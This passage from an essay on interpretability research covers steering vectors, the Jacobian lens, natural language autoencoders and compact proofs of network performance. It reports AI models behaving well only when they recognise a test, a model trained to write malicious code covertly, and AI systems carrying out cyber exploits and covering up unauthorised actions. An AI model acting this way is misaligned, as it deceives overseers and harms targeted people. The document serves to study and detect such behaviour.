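Another case did require access to activations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey then used a steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract to change a model's behaviour. When the team subtracted a vector associated with being under evaluation, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

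The experiment identified a likely cause but did not explain how Sonnet recognises a test. The intervention itself could also have produced the bad behaviour if the vector contained concepts related to misalignment as well as evaluation, though Google DeepMind considers this explanation unlikely.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to describe model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

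One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI likewise reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the written reasoning solved the Gemini case, but it may be less useful with later models, which makes methods that examine activations more urgent.

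There are also more incidents to investigate. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The "levels of abstraction" in Lindsey's update are different from Marr's levels. They seem to differ from one another in how much detail a description includes. A list of the 20 concepts a model is using is more abstract than a list of 200,000 active neurons, but both can describe the same representations. The shorter list may be enough for an investigator who wants to know whether a model had recognised a test.

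### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced one such description in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns activations from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words those activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

The lens works on the residual stream. The model chooses its next token from the version of this shared list of numbers at the final layer. The researchers calculate how a small change to the list at an earlier layer would affect the final one. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with an entry for every pair of numbers. They calculate it for many positions in 1,000 prompts and take the average:

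*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the list at the earlier layer for the token at position *t*, and *h*_final(*t*′) is the list at the final layer for the same token or a later one. To read a particular set of activations *h*, they calculate:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the table the model itself uses to turn final activations into a score for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive values that add up to one.

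Suppose, to simplify, that there is only one activation and it directly affects the score of the word "rugby". Raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3 in one prompt, by 0.1 in a second and by 0.2 in a third. The effects per unit are 3, 1 and 2, which average 2, so an activation of 0.5 adds 1 to the lens's score for "rugby". Averaging reduces the influence of any one prompt and leaves a general tendency to mention rugby.

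Two older methods also turn activations into words. The logit lens applies *W* directly, as if every layer used the same code as the final layer, and usually gives unreadable results in early layers. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens is better at finding those steps. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the text.

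The lens measures effects on output, so we should expect its words to be somewhat related to what the model says. The researchers tested whether the relationship was causal. They asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Sonnet said "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

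In a stricter test, the researchers split the activations recorded for a concept into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength succeeded in 5%, and in none when the researchers also prevented the swap from affecting the lens directions in later layers. This is good evidence that what a model can report depends on a small, specific part of its activations.

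The lens provides part of an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level. It identifies some of the representations, such as "nine" and "seven", but not the steps that lead from one to the other.

The lens readout was still useful in safety tests. The words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in it when the model's output gave no sign that it had recognised a test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

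A reassuring readout is much weaker evidence. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The directions it finds accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations. When these directions were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and drew many inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. Some harmful behaviour might therefore depend on processing the lens does not detect.

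Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since reduced the noise, some of which came from positions that distorted the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each, which mostly serves to discard the bad groups. It found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

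Natural language autoencoders give fuller descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for training two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a set of activations in ordinary text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Using this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they confirmed these findings by other means.

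That confirmation matters because nothing in the training directly rewards a true description. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts. Even so, in a benchmark where AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the descriptions did better than those using other methods. The descriptions are therefore useful for generating suspicions, but each one still needs checking.

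### Repairing a model

Finding the cause of a problem does not always show how to fix it. The steering vector made Anthropic's tests more informative but did not improve Sonnet 4.5's behavior.

Some repairs are simple once people state the goal properly. One sentence about priorities fixed Gemini's behaviour, and Smith and colleagues fixed their data by matching the formatting of the two groups. Both faults arose because people had specified something other than what they wanted, so the repairs came from the computational level.

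Research on the Jacobian lens used a claim about the algorithm to improve a model's behaviour. The claim was that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it reasons when nobody asks. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked for its reflections. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's output after training, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

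This is better evidence than a successful repair alone, because the researchers predicted the effect from their account and then reversed it by intervening on the representations involved. They did not need a complete account of the model, or even of the behaviour they changed.

### The defence of full reverse engineering

Supporters of full reverse engineering can accept all these results and still point out that a probe needs labelled examples of a problem, which people can supply only for problems they have thought of. Google DeepMind partly agrees. It still regards sparse autoencoders as powerful tools for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset when there is a clear target.

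Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described finding out how models work as being of overriding importance. He credited Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to "open the black box and understand all its pieces". The hope is that someone who understood all the pieces could find a dangerous mechanism without first knowing what to look for.

Google DeepMind's team gave superposition as one reason for its pessimism. That reason is weaker if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, but self-repair and long interactions with tools would still be obstacles.

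Others object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a ten-year deadline would have made this harder. yogesh argues that a field that pursues both understanding and a practical metric ends up prioritizing the metric.

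The examples of Newton and Darwin are less persuasive than they look, because they leave out all the curious people whose work led nowhere. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. It also points out that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Researchers had already passed a demanding test of this kind when they wired a curve detector by hand.

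### Using a mechanism to prove that a network works

Probes, audits and experiments can make people more confident in a network, but they don't guarantee how it will perform on untested inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses reverse engineering to obtain guarantees for small transformers. The researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

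The simplest way to prove how a network behaves is to run it on every possible input. This requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and it is feasible for a network that takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, since there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It is impractical for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

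Understanding the mechanism helps in writing a shorter proof, which has to cover many inputs with one argument. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Suppose the largest of the four numbers is 40 and its attention counts as 1. A 39 then gets about 1/3.4, or 0.29. In the hardest case, the other three numbers are all 39, but together they get only 0.87, so 40 still outweighs them. If the network followed this rule exactly and copied perfectly, the same comparison would cover every possible input.

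Real networks follow the rule only approximately, so a proof has to allow for the difference. It does this by assuming that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would harm performance most. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on the mechanism to different degrees. Three of them illustrate the trade-off:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
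|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and use these to cover the rest | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking even these one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. The networks are the same in every row, so the lower figures reflect gaps in the explanation, not extra mistakes by the networks.

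A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee in this method. Gross and colleagues prove that the calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network with this architecture, whatever its weights. If the explanation fits a network badly, the limit is low. This makes proofs a stricter test than many others, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for grading explanations found by any method. The better explanation should guarantee more accuracy with less calculation. Grading them this way could help researchers choose between rival circuits, though two different explanations could still tie.

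The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, small deviations with no describable pattern. If 100 deviations each add or subtract 0.1 at random, most of them cancel and the total is typically around 1, but a proof that cannot rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 10. In one strategy, using a cruder bound on the deviations in a single part of the network reduced the guarantee from 63% to about 0.0003%. The long tail of messy heuristics that Google DeepMind is willing to leave unexplained would be a serious problem for such proofs.

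The 2024 networks had attention but no layers of neurons. Yip and Agrawal, who both worked on these proofs, later helped give a compact account of a layer of neurons in their study of modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. None of this work provides a guarantee for a full-sized language model.

Gross and colleagues' method can in principle cover any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally. "Output the largest number" is easy to specify, and so is the set of possible inputs. A proof that an assistant gives harmless advice would need a definition of harmless advice that a computer could apply to every answer, and a description of the requests people will make. Both belong to the computational level, so even a complete account of the weights would not supply them.
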